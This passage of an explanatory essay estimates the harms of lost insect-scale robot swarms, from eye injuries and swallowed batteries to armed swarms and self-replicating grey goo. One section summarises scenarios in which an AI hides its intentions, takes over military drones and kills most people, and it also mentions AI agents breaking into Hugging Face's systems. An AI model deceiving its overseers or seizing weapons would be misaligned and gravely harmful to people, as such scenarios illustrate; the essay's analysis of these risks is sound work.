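| Landing airliner meets MIT robot | 1.29 g | 70 m/s | 3.2 J |
| Small drone in flight | 250 g | 15 m/s | 28 J |
| Aircraft meets small drone | 250 g | 70 m/s | 610 J |

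In *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its two injury limits for drones that fly over people. Under the stricter limit, a drone must not injure anyone as badly as a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules) would. The looser limit is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), and drones that meet only this limit may not fly over open-air crowds.

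About 5,800 of the MIT robots would have to strike at once to deliver 15 joules. That many could not hit a person together, because each is about four centimetres across and 5,800 of them side by side would cover some nine square metres. A single robot would have to fly at 150 metres per second to deliver that energy. Falling from a height makes little difference, since air resistance probably limits a robot this light to around 5 metres per second.

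A 250-gram drone at 15 metres per second carries 28 joules, nearly twice the stricter limit, but the US Code of Federal Regulations (2025) exempts drones of up to 250 grams (0.55 pounds) from the energy limits if they have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The exemption is less lax than it seems because the limits come from research on rigid debris, such as rocket fragments, whereas a drone bends and breaks on impact and passes on only part of its energy. Researchers working for the FAA ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 kinds of drone. The FAA concluded from their data that a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, would in one orientation have to hit a head with 176 joules (130 foot-pounds) to do as much damage as a rigid object with 15 joules (11 foot-pounds).

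Drone makers and the researchers themselves called the limits too strict, and Europe's aviation regulator argued for 80 joules. Other commenters worried about children and elderly people, because the stricter limit averages the risk over the whole population. The accident in Orlando suggests that this concern was justified. The drone weighed just under a kilogram, and at 15 metres per second it would have carried about 110 joules, well below the Phantom figure, yet the boy it struck in the chest needed surgery.

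This argument doesn't affect insect-scale robots, which are below the strictest proposed limit by a factor of thousands. At their own flying speeds, they can't break bones or cause concussion, even if as many as could reach one person hit at once. Small size alone does not rule out injuries that depend on a very small point of contact.

### Eyes and airways

The eye is the obvious weak spot. *Biomechanics of open-globe injury* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on human and animal eyes and reports that energy per unit of contact area predicts eye damage better than energy alone. Pig eyes had a 50 per cent risk of a bruised cornea at 1,503 joules per square metre, and human eyes had a 50 per cent risk of rupture at 35,519 joules per square metre.

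If the MIT robot hit an eye at 2 metres per second and all its energy went through one square millimetre, the impact would deliver about 2,600 joules per square metre, enough for a bruise but far too little for a rupture. Reaching the rupture figure would require concentrating the energy on a spot 0.3 millimetres across, about the width of a fine needle. An impact that narrow is more like one from a splinter than one from a ball, and the experiments behind the rupture figure used objects such as pellets, rods and baseballs.

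Force is a better guide to the harm sharp objects can do. Wang and colleagues list a test in which a 0.3-millimetre needle pierced the white of a human eye with 0.23 newtons. A robot pushing with its full lift exerts about a tenth of that. In a collision, however, it might stop within a millimetre, which takes an average force of about 2.6 newtons. A broken wing strut could therefore pierce an eye in principle, but a blunt end could not, because even a flat probe one millimetre wide needed about 30 newtons to get through the cornea.

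These calculations extrapolate beyond the data. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a review of police projectiles, finds no consensus on which measurement best predicts lasting damage. The robot looks harmless if judged by total energy, because *Penetrating eye injury by dart* cites damage to the cornea from 0.184 joules upwards, about 70 times what the robot carries. A scratch seems plausible and a ruptured eye very unlikely, which would match the pattern of ordinary eye injuries. *Profile of eye-related emergency department visits in Ontario* reports 100,152 visits by adults for a foreign body on the eye and 83,480 for scratches, but only 132 for ruptures or cuts in which the eye lost tissue or tissue bulged out.

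A single robot can cause such an injury, and a motorcyclist without a visor is in more danger than someone standing in the orchard. At 30 metres per second, the impact energy is about three times the 0.184 joules in the dart report. In *Ocular Injuries Due to Insect Spines (Ophthalmia Nodosa)*, Tamilarsan, Jaafar and colleagues (2022) describe four motorcyclists who got insects in their eyes while riding. Fine insect hairs lodged in the cornea, and the doctors couldn't remove them all, but the patients recovered well after one to three months of treatment. Robots have no such hairs, but fibreglass fragments might lodge in the cornea in a similar way.

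Heavier drones have caused much worse harm. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* cites reports of ruptured eyes in nine-year-olds and a fractured skull in a 13-year-old.

The case for harm to the airways is weaker. People do inhale and swallow flying insects, and *Unusual Reactions to Hymenoptera Stings* warns that a sting in the throat can be fatal, but the danger comes from swelling caused by venom, which a robot doesn't have. The microscopic robot, at 340 micrometres, is too large to reach deep into the lungs, because the nose and throat trap most particles wider than about 10 micrometres.

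A child who swallowed a robot could be injured by its battery. If a coin-shaped lithium battery lodges in the gullet, its current makes the surrounding fluid caustic and can cause severe burns within two hours. The worst cases mostly involve batteries about two centimetres wide. The battery in the Chinese robot is much smaller and more likely to pass through, but it has a similar voltage. This may be the most serious injury that one lost insect-scale robot could cause, and no one seems to have tested the risk.

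### Roads, aircraft and crowds

A car would hit an insect-scale robot with about as much force as it hits a large beetle. Robots this small would cause trouble on the roads only if a great many were in one place. In June 2015, mayflies piled up so deeply on a bridge over the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania that motorcycles skidded and crashed, and the authorities closed it. If each pollinator covers one square centimetre, the grower's entire swarm would cover one square metre of road. Covering a hundred metres of a two-lane road would take about seven million robots.

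The bridge lights had attracted the mayflies. A swarm that finds its charging trays by looking for a lamp could gather at street lights in the same way, so the average density of lost robots may be a poor guide to where they cause problems. Winfield and colleagues anticipate that floating robots might similarly clump into "robot-bergs", named after fatbergs, the lumps of fat that block sewers.

Aircraft engines can withstand more than a swarm this size is likely to put into them. US certification rules include a test with up to 16 small birds of 85 grams each, after which the engine must still produce three quarters of its thrust. Together the birds weigh 1.36 kilograms, as much as 13,600 pollinators. If the ten thousand pollinators were spread through the lowest ten metres of air over a one-hectare orchard, a jet engine with a two-square-metre intake would take in about 20 of them, weighing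 two grams in total, even if it crossed the orchard at that height.

Robots are harder than birds, and collision research sponsored by the FAA found that drones damage aircraft structures more than birds of the same weight do. In January 2025, a man in Los Angeles flew a drone weighing under 250 grams towards a wildfire and lost sight of it. It tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft, but the crew landed safely. At the same relative speed, an MIT robot would have had about half a per cent of the drone's kinetic energy.

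An airliner's pitot tubes may be more vulnerable to a swarm than its engines. These narrow, forward-facing pipes are used to measure airspeed and have openings less than a centimetre wide. In February 1996, a Boeing 757 crashed off the Dominican Republic after one of its pitot tubes became blocked, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators suspected a wasp's nest, although nobody recovered the tubes. Most of today's flying robots are too wide to enter a tube whole, but a fragment might fit, and one would be enough to block it. However, an airliner has several tubes, and the 757's crew had other readings they could have trusted.

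A swarm can also cause disruption without touching anything. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport near London on and off for more than a day, affecting about 140,000 passengers. The police never found a drone. Panic in a crowd can be more dangerous. In Turin in June 2017, a false alarm in a square full of football fans set off a crush that injured more than 1,500 people. In its comments on the FAA's rule, New York City raised the possibility that drones could agitate a confined crowd. A few hundred buzzing robots might be enough to do so, but nobody has studied how a crowd would respond to them.

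### Electrical faults and fires

A robot with metal parts can cause a short circuit if it touches two conductors at once. Foil balloons do this to overhead power lines, and Californian power companies attribute hundreds of outages a year to them. A robot four centimetres across is too small to bridge the gap between overhead lines, but it could bridge contacts inside an open cabinet or on a circuit board. In Texas, tawny crazy ants crowd into switch boxes and their bodies foul the contacts. One robot in the wrong place could disable one device, but a wider outage would require robots to reach several important cabinets, most of which have covers or filters.

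A burning match releases roughly 1,000 joules, over seven times what the Chinese robot's battery stores. A damaged lithium battery can release more energy than it stores as electricity because its materials also burn. One robot might therefore conceivably ignite very dry grass. Ten thousand such batteries store 1.3 megajoules, about as much energy as 30 grams of petrol. This total would matter if the robots were packed into their charging trays, but lost robots are usually scattered.

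### Litter and wildlife

For comparison with the waste from lost robots, the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that the world discarded 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic goods in 2022.

| Robot | Mass of a million | Mass of a billion | Time in which the world discards as much as the billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic robot, 8 micrograms | 8 g | 8 kg | 0.004 seconds |
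| Imagined pollinator, 0.1 g | 100 kg | 100 tonnes | 51 seconds |
| MIT robot, 1.29 g | 1.3 tonnes | 1,290 tonnes | 11 minutes |

Even a billion lost robots would add little to the total weight of the world's electronic waste. The 191 drones left in the harbour after the Melbourne show weighed about 138 kilograms, more than a million robotic pollinators would. People can collect a discarded television and recycle it, but Bluth warns that scattered devices too small to retrieve could build up as electronic contamination. Bluth also notes that researchers are working on materials that degrade.

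The metal that a lost swarm would leave in the soil seems a minor concern for one orchard. European rules let organic farmers spread an average of four kilograms of copper per hectare each year as a fungicide. The grower's swarm weighs one kilogram, so even if it were solid copper, it would be within that limit. Losing a swarm every year would be a greater concern, particularly if the robots contained something more toxic than copper.

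Many insect-scale robots flap their wings with a piezoelectric ceramic, and the usual kind is about 60 per cent lead by weight. If this ceramic made up a tenth of a robotic pollinator's weight, the robot would contain about 6 milligrams of lead. A small pellet of lead shot weighs around 70 milligrams, and in experiments some doves died after swallowing just one. By this estimate, a bird would have to eat about a dozen robots to take in as much lead, and the ceramic probably dissolves more slowly than metallic lead.

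A bird that mistook the robots for insects could easily eat a dozen. For floating robots that monitor pollution, Winfield and colleagues recommend a design that wildlife cannot swallow. Designers can follow that advice for a robot the size of a football but not for one the size of a bee, because many birds, bats and fish hunt prey of that size. A single robot could injure an animal by blocking its gut. Robots could affect a population only if they were common compared with real prey, which is more likely in one pond or orchard than across a region.

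Robots that keep working could also interfere with pollination. A summer beehive holds about 50,000 bees, so ten thousand robots would equal a fifth of a hive. They take no nectar, so they would not compete with bees for food, but they might damage flowers by visiting them too often. In raspberry fields in Argentina, researchers found that extremely frequent visits by introduced bumblebees damaged the flowers and reduced fruit quality. Robots rewarded for flower visits, like those in the earlier example of bad training, could do the same to a few trees.

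### Robots that go on recording

A lost robot with a camera could keep photographing people without their consent. The MIT robot's sensors are poorly suited to this because they only track its own movement, but a later pollinating robot might carry a proper camera to find blossom.

Lack of energy would not stop a robot from taking pictures. If each picture used 10 millijoules, a robot sitting in a hedge could take a hundred a day for months on no more power than the Chinese robot would use while asleep. A memory chip light enough for the robot to carry could hold them. Sending them is harder because the robot's radio has a short range. Most of the pictures would stay on the robot until somebody found it, unless other robots passed them along.

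A single robot can invade a household's privacy, and a swarm of ten thousand could do so across a town. Winfield and colleagues recommend that robots process images on board and delete them quickly. This would limit the damage if a robot only lost its link, but not if a software fault stopped the deletion. People who find such a robot can't tell whether it has been recording, and may reasonably assume that it has.

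They may not be able to tell whose it is either. Winfield and colleagues suggest putting contact details or a QR code on each robot. The simplest QR code is a grid of 21 by 21 squares, so with squares a tenth of a millimetre wide it would fit on a bee-sized robot, and a finder could read it through a magnifier. But a label helps only if somebody finds the robot, and a motorcyclist with a scratched eye probably wouldn't have it. If several growers in a valley used the same model, even a photograph would identify only the manufacturer.

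A minor accident could become more serious if no one knows who owns the swarm. Winfield and colleagues point out that people might mistake firefighting drones for military ones. If an unmarked swarm from an orchard drifted onto an air base or over a border, officials might take it for espionage and respond before anyone had traced where it came from.

### How far could the harm spread?

The most credible harms are local. One robot could scratch an eye, burn a child's esophagus if swallowed, or record people at home. A few thousand could pollute a pond or damage the blossom on some trees. A death is possible, most likely from a swallowed battery or a road accident, but losing control of a swarm would not cause one without bad luck.

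The robots could cause regional harm only if they reached a critical place or frightened the people who run it. An airport closure is the most plausible example, because Gatwick closed without anyone proving that a drone was there. Causing a long power cut or the decline of a local bird population would take far more robots, or robots that gathered in the worst possible places.

It is hard to construct a scenario in which an unarmed swarm causes global harm. Even adding 1 per cent to the world's electronic waste for a year would take about 480 billion MIT robots, or around 60 for every person on Earth. No accident with a purchased swarm could release that many. Weapons would change the estimate of local harm, and if the robots could copy themselves, their number would no longer be limited to those purchased.

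Some of these judgements are much better supported than others. The limits on impact and total mass follow from arithmetic and hold for any robot of the same weight and speed. The eye estimates use thresholds measured with larger objects. The claims about swallowed batteries, blocked pitot tubes, slippery roads, short circuits, crowd panic, poisoned birds and damaged blossom rest only on analogy. Some of these could be tested cheaply without a working robot, for example by checking whether swallows will chase a dummy of the right size.

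## How much worse would the loss of an armed swarm be?

Arming the robots removes most of the limits on the harm they can do, because the harm then depends on what each robot carries and hardly at all on its speed. Ten thousand lost robots that can each attack once could make up to ten thousand attacks, whereas the same number of lost pollinators might scratch a few eyes. There is no public record of an armed insect-scale robot, so the evidence comes from larger weapons and from arguments about weapons nobody has built.

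### The time it takes to stop a weapon

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines the accidental harm that could come from autonomous weapons, defined as weapons that select and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do after a failure before people correct it. This depends on how dangerous each attack is, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long people take to stop it. Because copies of a weapon usually share the same software flaws, he argues that a military should add up the damage potential of every copy in use at the same time.

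Scharre gives no formula, but if we leave range aside, his argument amounts to

D = N × h × min(rT, m)

where:

- D is the total harm
- N is the number of weapons with the fault
- h is the average harm done by one attack
- r is the number of attacks each weapon makes per minute
- T is the number of minutes until people stop the weapons
- m is the most attacks each weapon can make.

Suppose each faulty weapon attacks the wrong thing once every five minutes and can make four attacks in all. The number of wrongful attacks is then:

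| Weapons with the fault | Stopped after 5 minutes | Stopped after 15 minutes | Never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

After 20 minutes, a stop command achieves nothing because the weapons have no attacks left. If they attacked every ten seconds, they would use up their attacks in 40 seconds, less than the 100 seconds the grower needed just to work out which pollinators had gone silent. With weapons that fast, people can limit the damage only through decisions they make before release, such as how many to send and how much harm each can do.

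Scharre's preferred safeguard is to require a person to approve each attack. If the hundred weapons had to wait for approval and the operator halted them all after the first mistake, there would be one wrongful attack instead of hundreds. He argues that thousands of copies of one program could easily make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might still fail less often than a person.

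A weapon with a low failure rate can also fail many times if it is used often enough. If it wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000, it would make about a hundred such attacks over a million encounters, even though a buyer might reasonably call it safe.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot fires missiles from the ground and detects and identifies targets automatically. Its crew can approve each launch or let it fire by itself.

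In late March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The equipment that identifies aircraft to friendly radars failed to prevent the mistake, and a Pentagon advisory board later noted that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. The operator could have refused to fire but accepted the machine's identification, and the battery shot down the jet, killing its crew. According to Scharre, an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

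The Army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. Just over a week later, one battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator made the battery ready for a possible launch, but it was still set to fire automatically, so it fired immediately. Its missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

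Standby was a safeguard, but it seems to have made the operator wrongly believe that one more step remained before launch. Each accident also had several causes, and fixing any one of them might have saved the aircraft.

The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign, but they were very rare relative to the 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Scharre argues that human control did little to prevent the first mistake but kept it from becoming a series. An autonomous Patriot that nobody could switch off might have gone on misidentifying aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is speculation, but it has some support. The day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

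Patriot crews never lost control in the serious sense, because they could still shut the system down. They also worked close to it. Scharre notes that people who operate today's automatic defensive weapons can physically disable them and communicate with them by cable. Operators of a dispersed swarm could do neither, so for an armed version of the grower's robots, T could easily be as long as the robots keep working.

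Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that the prospect of weapons firing on their own side faster than people can intervene encourages militaries to keep a human failsafe. Jamming gives them a reason to do without one, because a weapon that has to wait for approval is useless when the enemy blocks its radio.

### What a weapon does when nobody can reach it

The harm an armed drone can do after losing its link depends heavily on what its designers chose to let it do without one. Scharre distinguishes three options. A fail-safe drone attacks only targets that people approved beforehand. A fail-dangerous drone may also use limited force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly drone may attack new targets it finds on its own. Only the fail-safe option resembles the failsafes on show drones, and even a fail-safe drone could carry out an approved attack that its operators now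 want to cancel.

The length of the flight matters too. Scharre compares two existing weapons that attack radars. One is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator has chosen. The other can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but the second has over thirty times as long to find the wrong one, and its operators may have no way to call it back.

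*Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes a US Air Force test in December 2020 in which two cooperating bombs hit the wrong target. The Air Force said afterwards that someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target never reached the bombs' navigation systems and they went to a preset failsafe location. That result is reassuring on a test range, but it also shows one mistake affecting every weapon in the group, in this case only two.

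A lost weapon can cause trouble without attacking anyone. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a mad guard dog, and credits the disarmament researcher John Borrie with the idea that such weapons could accidentally turn an area into a kind of minefield. People would have to stay out of it even if most of the weapons had stopped working.

In the 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, notes that mines still injure civilians decades after a war but stay where they are, whereas a lost drone could look for new victims. Stray bullets and shells mostly endanger people within a few miles of the fighting, but an autonomous drone could travel much further or wait much longer before it struck.

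Turchin guesses that a drone that recharges itself might cover ten kilometres a day. If it set off in a random direction each morning, after a year it would typically be about 190 kilometres from where it started, and a search would have to cover an area slightly larger than Bulgaria. He admits that a drone's moving parts might not last that long. A phone can run for years if someone keeps charging it, but it has no wings or motors to wear out.

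The comparison with mines is more convincing for drones that have stopped moving. An armed robot may remain dangerous after its battery dies, whereas a dead pollinator robot is only litter. Verbruggen likens the failed members of a swarm to unexploded cluster munitions, small bombs that scatter over a wide area and can kill whoever picks them up later. Small size adds to the danger, because a child might not recognise an insect-sized object as a weapon.

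Mines also show how rules can fail in practice. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre explains that countries could lawfully use landmines if they marked and recorded the minefields. Many instead scattered them from the air, which left nobody with a reliable map. A swarm lost by accident would have no map either, and its owner might not know which country to warn. Some rules require mines to deactivate themselves after a set time, and the same requirement could apply to robots.

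### Four conditions for a global danger

Losing control of one armed swarm could kill many people in one place. Turchin lists four conditions that would have to be met for drone swarms to threaten the whole world, based on the usual objections to the idea. Some of these conditions have held up better than others since 2018.

**General AI arrives late.** Turchin assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be more dangerous than any drone. Swarms would therefore matter most if superintelligence arrived several years after engineers had fitted something like a self-driving car's software into a tiny robot. For insect-scale robots, the reverse seems to be happening. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, while MIT's latest flying robot could do little more than hold a position chosen for it. Hand-sized drones are much closer to what Turchin had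 in mind, because they can carry a computer that recognises objects. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, if it ever does, so this condition could still be met.

**No robot yet combines a price below a dollar with the abilities that would make that price alarming.** Turchin estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the price of each to a seventh, or by about 18 per cent for every doubling of production. On that basis, a ten-dollar toy would eventually cost about $1.40. He also relied on a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, but actual sales seem to have been a small fraction of that. In 2026, the small attack drones used in Ukraine typically cost hundreds of dollars. The flying robots in this size class are laboratory prototypes without a market price. The microscopic swimmer built by Lassiter and colleagues cost less than a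 dollar, but it works only in liquid and moves less than half a metre a day.

**Defences lag behind.** This condition has come closest to being met, at least for larger drones. Turchin argues that defences are expensive and appear only after the weapons they are meant to stop. In Ukraine, both sides have struggled to stop cheap drones despite jamming, guns and interceptor drones, and have resorted to hanging nets over roads. An insect-scale robot would be harder to detect, but a closed window or a moderate breeze would stop today's versions. Defences may also work less well against an accident than an attack, because the owner's guards might mistake the swarm for a friendly one or might not be on alert.

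**Turchin's scenario assumes that militaries want swarms that can kill civilians on a large scale.** In it, powerful states race to build swarms as strategic weapons, as they once built nuclear arsenals. Ukraine already makes millions of small drones a year, and in 2023 the United States announced plans to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Verbruggen found no true swarms in battle in early 2021. Ukrainian units have since reportedly used small groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, but most drones there still have individual pilots. No state has announced a swarm intended to kill civilians in large numbers. Scharre doubts that autonomous weapons aimed at people would have much military value, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot.

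In 2026, the first condition is uncertain, the second is unmet, the third is partly met for larger drones, and the fourth has moved in a worrying direction. None of the four is clearly met for insect-scale weapons.

Turchin concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival. He thinks they are much more likely to add to the destruction of a world war that also involved nuclear or biological weapons, and that the combination could bring down civilisation. His route to extinction includes an accident in which someone mistakenly orders a huge stockpile of drones to attack everyone. He puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1 per cent, but gives no time period and doesn't show how he reached the figure.

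That number is hard to interpret. The four conditions aren't independent, since an arms race would increase production, which would lower prices and put more pressure on defences. If they were independent, a 32 per cent chance of each would give about a 1 per cent chance of all four. The estimate is best read as Turchin's view that the danger is small but worth attention.

### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

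Much of this debate began with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the film, tiny armed drones identify and kill people, and terrorists soon obtain them. Its creator, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wanted to show that such weapons can cause mass destruction because nothing limits how many someone can launch.

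Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms and terrorism, partly agrees. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he applies the label only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous. His reasons are that such a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties, since its owner can keep adding drones, and that it can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, let alone recognise a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight. Kallenborn thinks a very large swarm would have to choose its own targets because people couldn't direct so many drones, so the two problems would tend to occur together.

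The first reason is weaker than it looks. Armies can also buy as many rifles as they like, although each rifle needs someone to fire it. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn supports his claim about easy scaling with Intel's light shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But the drones in a light show are a fleet, not a swarm, as Verbruggen points out about the 2018 Winter Olympics show. Members of a swarm also have to share a radio network, so flying a larger fleet doesn't prove that anyone can run a larger swarm.

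Evidence from combat was also scarce when Kallenborn wrote. His closest example was an attack on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018. He counts ten drones and considers the exact damage hard to judge because there is little evidence and both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Turchin describes an attack on a Russian base in Syria that involved 31 drones and caused millions of dollars in damage. Analysts' estimates for enormous attacks deserve little confidence if they can't agree on the size of a small one.

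Kallenborn's second reason matters more for accidents. A lost weapon that can't recognise a civilian is dangerous wherever it goes, whatever the size of its swarm. He wrote that recognising civilians reliably might need nearly human intelligence. AI systems have become much better at interpreting images since then, but the best ones run on computers that no insect-scale robot could carry.

Labelling armed swarms weapons of mass destruction could change how governments respond to losing one. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people, and to 70 per cent if it lost control of those weapons. If people came to see armed swarms the same way, an accidental loss could become a reason for another country to intervene.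 The label would also bring swarms under treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in space.

Scharre rejected the film's scenario soon after its release. The think tank where he works published a summary of his reply, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in which he calls the film effective propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he attributes to it:

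- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considers all of these questionable and some fanciful. Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and others replied that states do have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult and that terrorists could obtain the drones.

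An accident doesn't depend on the last two assumptions, because nobody has to steal a swarm that its owner has launched by mistake or can't call back. Scharre's reply is a better answer to fears of terrorism than to fears of losing control. He had taken the fear of losing control seriously in his own report nearly two years earlier. The accident he worries about also requires far fewer weapons than the film's mass killings, since a few dozen in the wrong place could kill civilians or escalate a crisis between two armed states.

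### When an AI system is in command

In some well-known stories about tiny killer drones, people lose control of the AI that commands the drones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that hides its intentions until it can act, then uses microscopic factories to produce mosquito-like robots all over the world. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems kill most people with biological weapons and use drones against the survivors. The drones in both stories work properly and obey the AI, so a better failsafe or a more reliable radio link would not help.

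Turchin suggests that the two dangers may be connected. The AI in Bostrom's scenario invents its own weapons, but a less capable AI might not have time to do that and could take over existing military robots instead. A large stockpile would then be dangerous even if its owners had never lost a drone, because the AI would also control the stop command.

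## What would change if the robots could copy themselves?

The grower bought ten thousand robots and can lose no more than that. If each robot could build another, the size of the original purchase would hardly matter. Engineers call a machine that can build working copies of itself a replicator. Nobody is known to have built one that can feed itself outdoors, but the idea worries people because the number of robots could double with each round of copying.

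A population that doubles n times grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams. To grow from one gram to that mass, replicators made of carbon would need

n = log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 59 doublings

| Doublings | Mass grown from one gram |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 kg |
| 20 | 1 tonne |
| 30 | 1,100 tonnes |
| 40 | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 50 | 1.1 billion tonnes |
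| 59 | 580 billion tonnes |

The grower's ten thousand pollinators weigh a kilogram in total. They would need 49 doublings to reach about 500 trillion kilograms, while a single pollinator would need 62. If each doubling took a day, losing one robot instead of ten thousand would delay reaching that mass by only 13 days.

Exponential growth is easy to overlook until late. Ten doublings before the end, the replicators would contain only a thousandth of the biosphere's carbon. At one doubling a day, a single gram of replicators would reach that point in seven weeks and consume the rest in ten more days.

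### Grey goo

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described this danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made the name "grey goo" familiar. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms, with tiny arms that put molecules together by following instructions on a tape. If it handled a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. One such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals would become more than 68 billion in ten hours (passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). At that rate, 59 doublings take a little over 16 hours.

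Drexler pointed out that replicators in a bottle of chemicals would run out of material long before their numbers became astronomical. He worried instead about artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, which might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start this.

### What would stop the doubling?

Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to put numbers on these fears. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of whole ecosystems. The programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

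Freitas starts with a worst case in which the smallest workable replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. His figure for the carbon in living things is twice the one used above, which adds only one doubling. If replicators were already spread evenly through everything alive, they could convert it all in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that half-finished machines help build others. If each copy has to be complete before it starts work, the conversion takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

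He then considers what would slow them down:

| Case | Main limit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly through all living matter | Copying speed | 2 hours |
| Released in one place | Wind of 10 m/s | About a month |
| Global warming held to 4°C | Waste heat | About 20 months |
| Floating dust that builds itself from air | Sunlight and carbon dioxide | 2 days to block out the sun |
| A film growing on rock | Sunlight | 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life |

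The second row matters most for an accident, because an accident usually starts in one place. A patch of replicators that can feed only at its edge stops growing exponentially. Its radius increases at a steady speed, so its area grows with the square of time.

**Materials.** A replicator can copy itself only as fast as it can collect its scarcest ingredient. The designs that Freitas examined contain up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 per cent in a human body, so a shortage of sulphur could make copying about 40 times slower. A careful designer might avoid sulphur. The grower's pollinators would have a harder problem, because an orchard has plenty of carbon and water but very little lithium for batteries.

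The energy needed to build each copy would limit how fast the robots could multiply. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicator takes about 100 megajoules, so a tenth-of-a-gram pollinator would take 10,000 joules. A square centimetre of solar cell that collects 10 milliwatts for eight hours a day would need 35 days to supply this, even if the robot never flew. Six months of perfect sunshine would allow five doublings, enough to turn ten thousand pollinators into 320,000. Smaller machines would copy faster because they have more surface to collect sunlight relative to the volume they must build. Freitas estimates that a solar replicator two thousandths of a millimetre across would take 3 to 15 hours to copy itself.

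**Heat.** This is the limit on which Freitas relies most. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is warmer. The extra power it radiates is

P = 4πR²εσ(T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is how readily its surface radiates (0.97 in his calculation), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and T₀ and T₁ are the surface temperatures before and after warming. For a rise from 281 to 285 kelvin, P is about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times as much power as humanity uses. Dividing the energy by the power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Replicators in more of a hurry would heat the planet further. At the boiling point of water, they could finish in about 16 days, but their food would have boiled first.

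A small outbreak would also show up as a hot spot. Freitas puts the average amount of living matter on land at 10 kilograms per square metre. At that density, replicators that consumed each patch in a day would release about 11,600 watts per square metre, more than ten times as much as noon sunlight. If they took a year over each patch, they would release only 32 watts per square metre and be much easier to miss. But slow replicators would also have to consume living matter faster than it regrows, which Freitas estimates would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

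Freitas's conclusion that there would be time to respond depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler has argued that a nearly perfect process could waste a thousandth as much energy, which would cut 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replies that nobody has a design for such a process, and that a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful. That seems reasonable for any early machine, but it is an engineering judgement that the laws of physics don't guarantee.

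"Early" detection could still come late for the people nearby. In one example, heat begins to slow the replicators when together they weigh 50 million tonnes, a thousandth of one per cent of all living matter. To reach that weight, they would have to strip the living matter from at least 5,000 square kilometres of average land.

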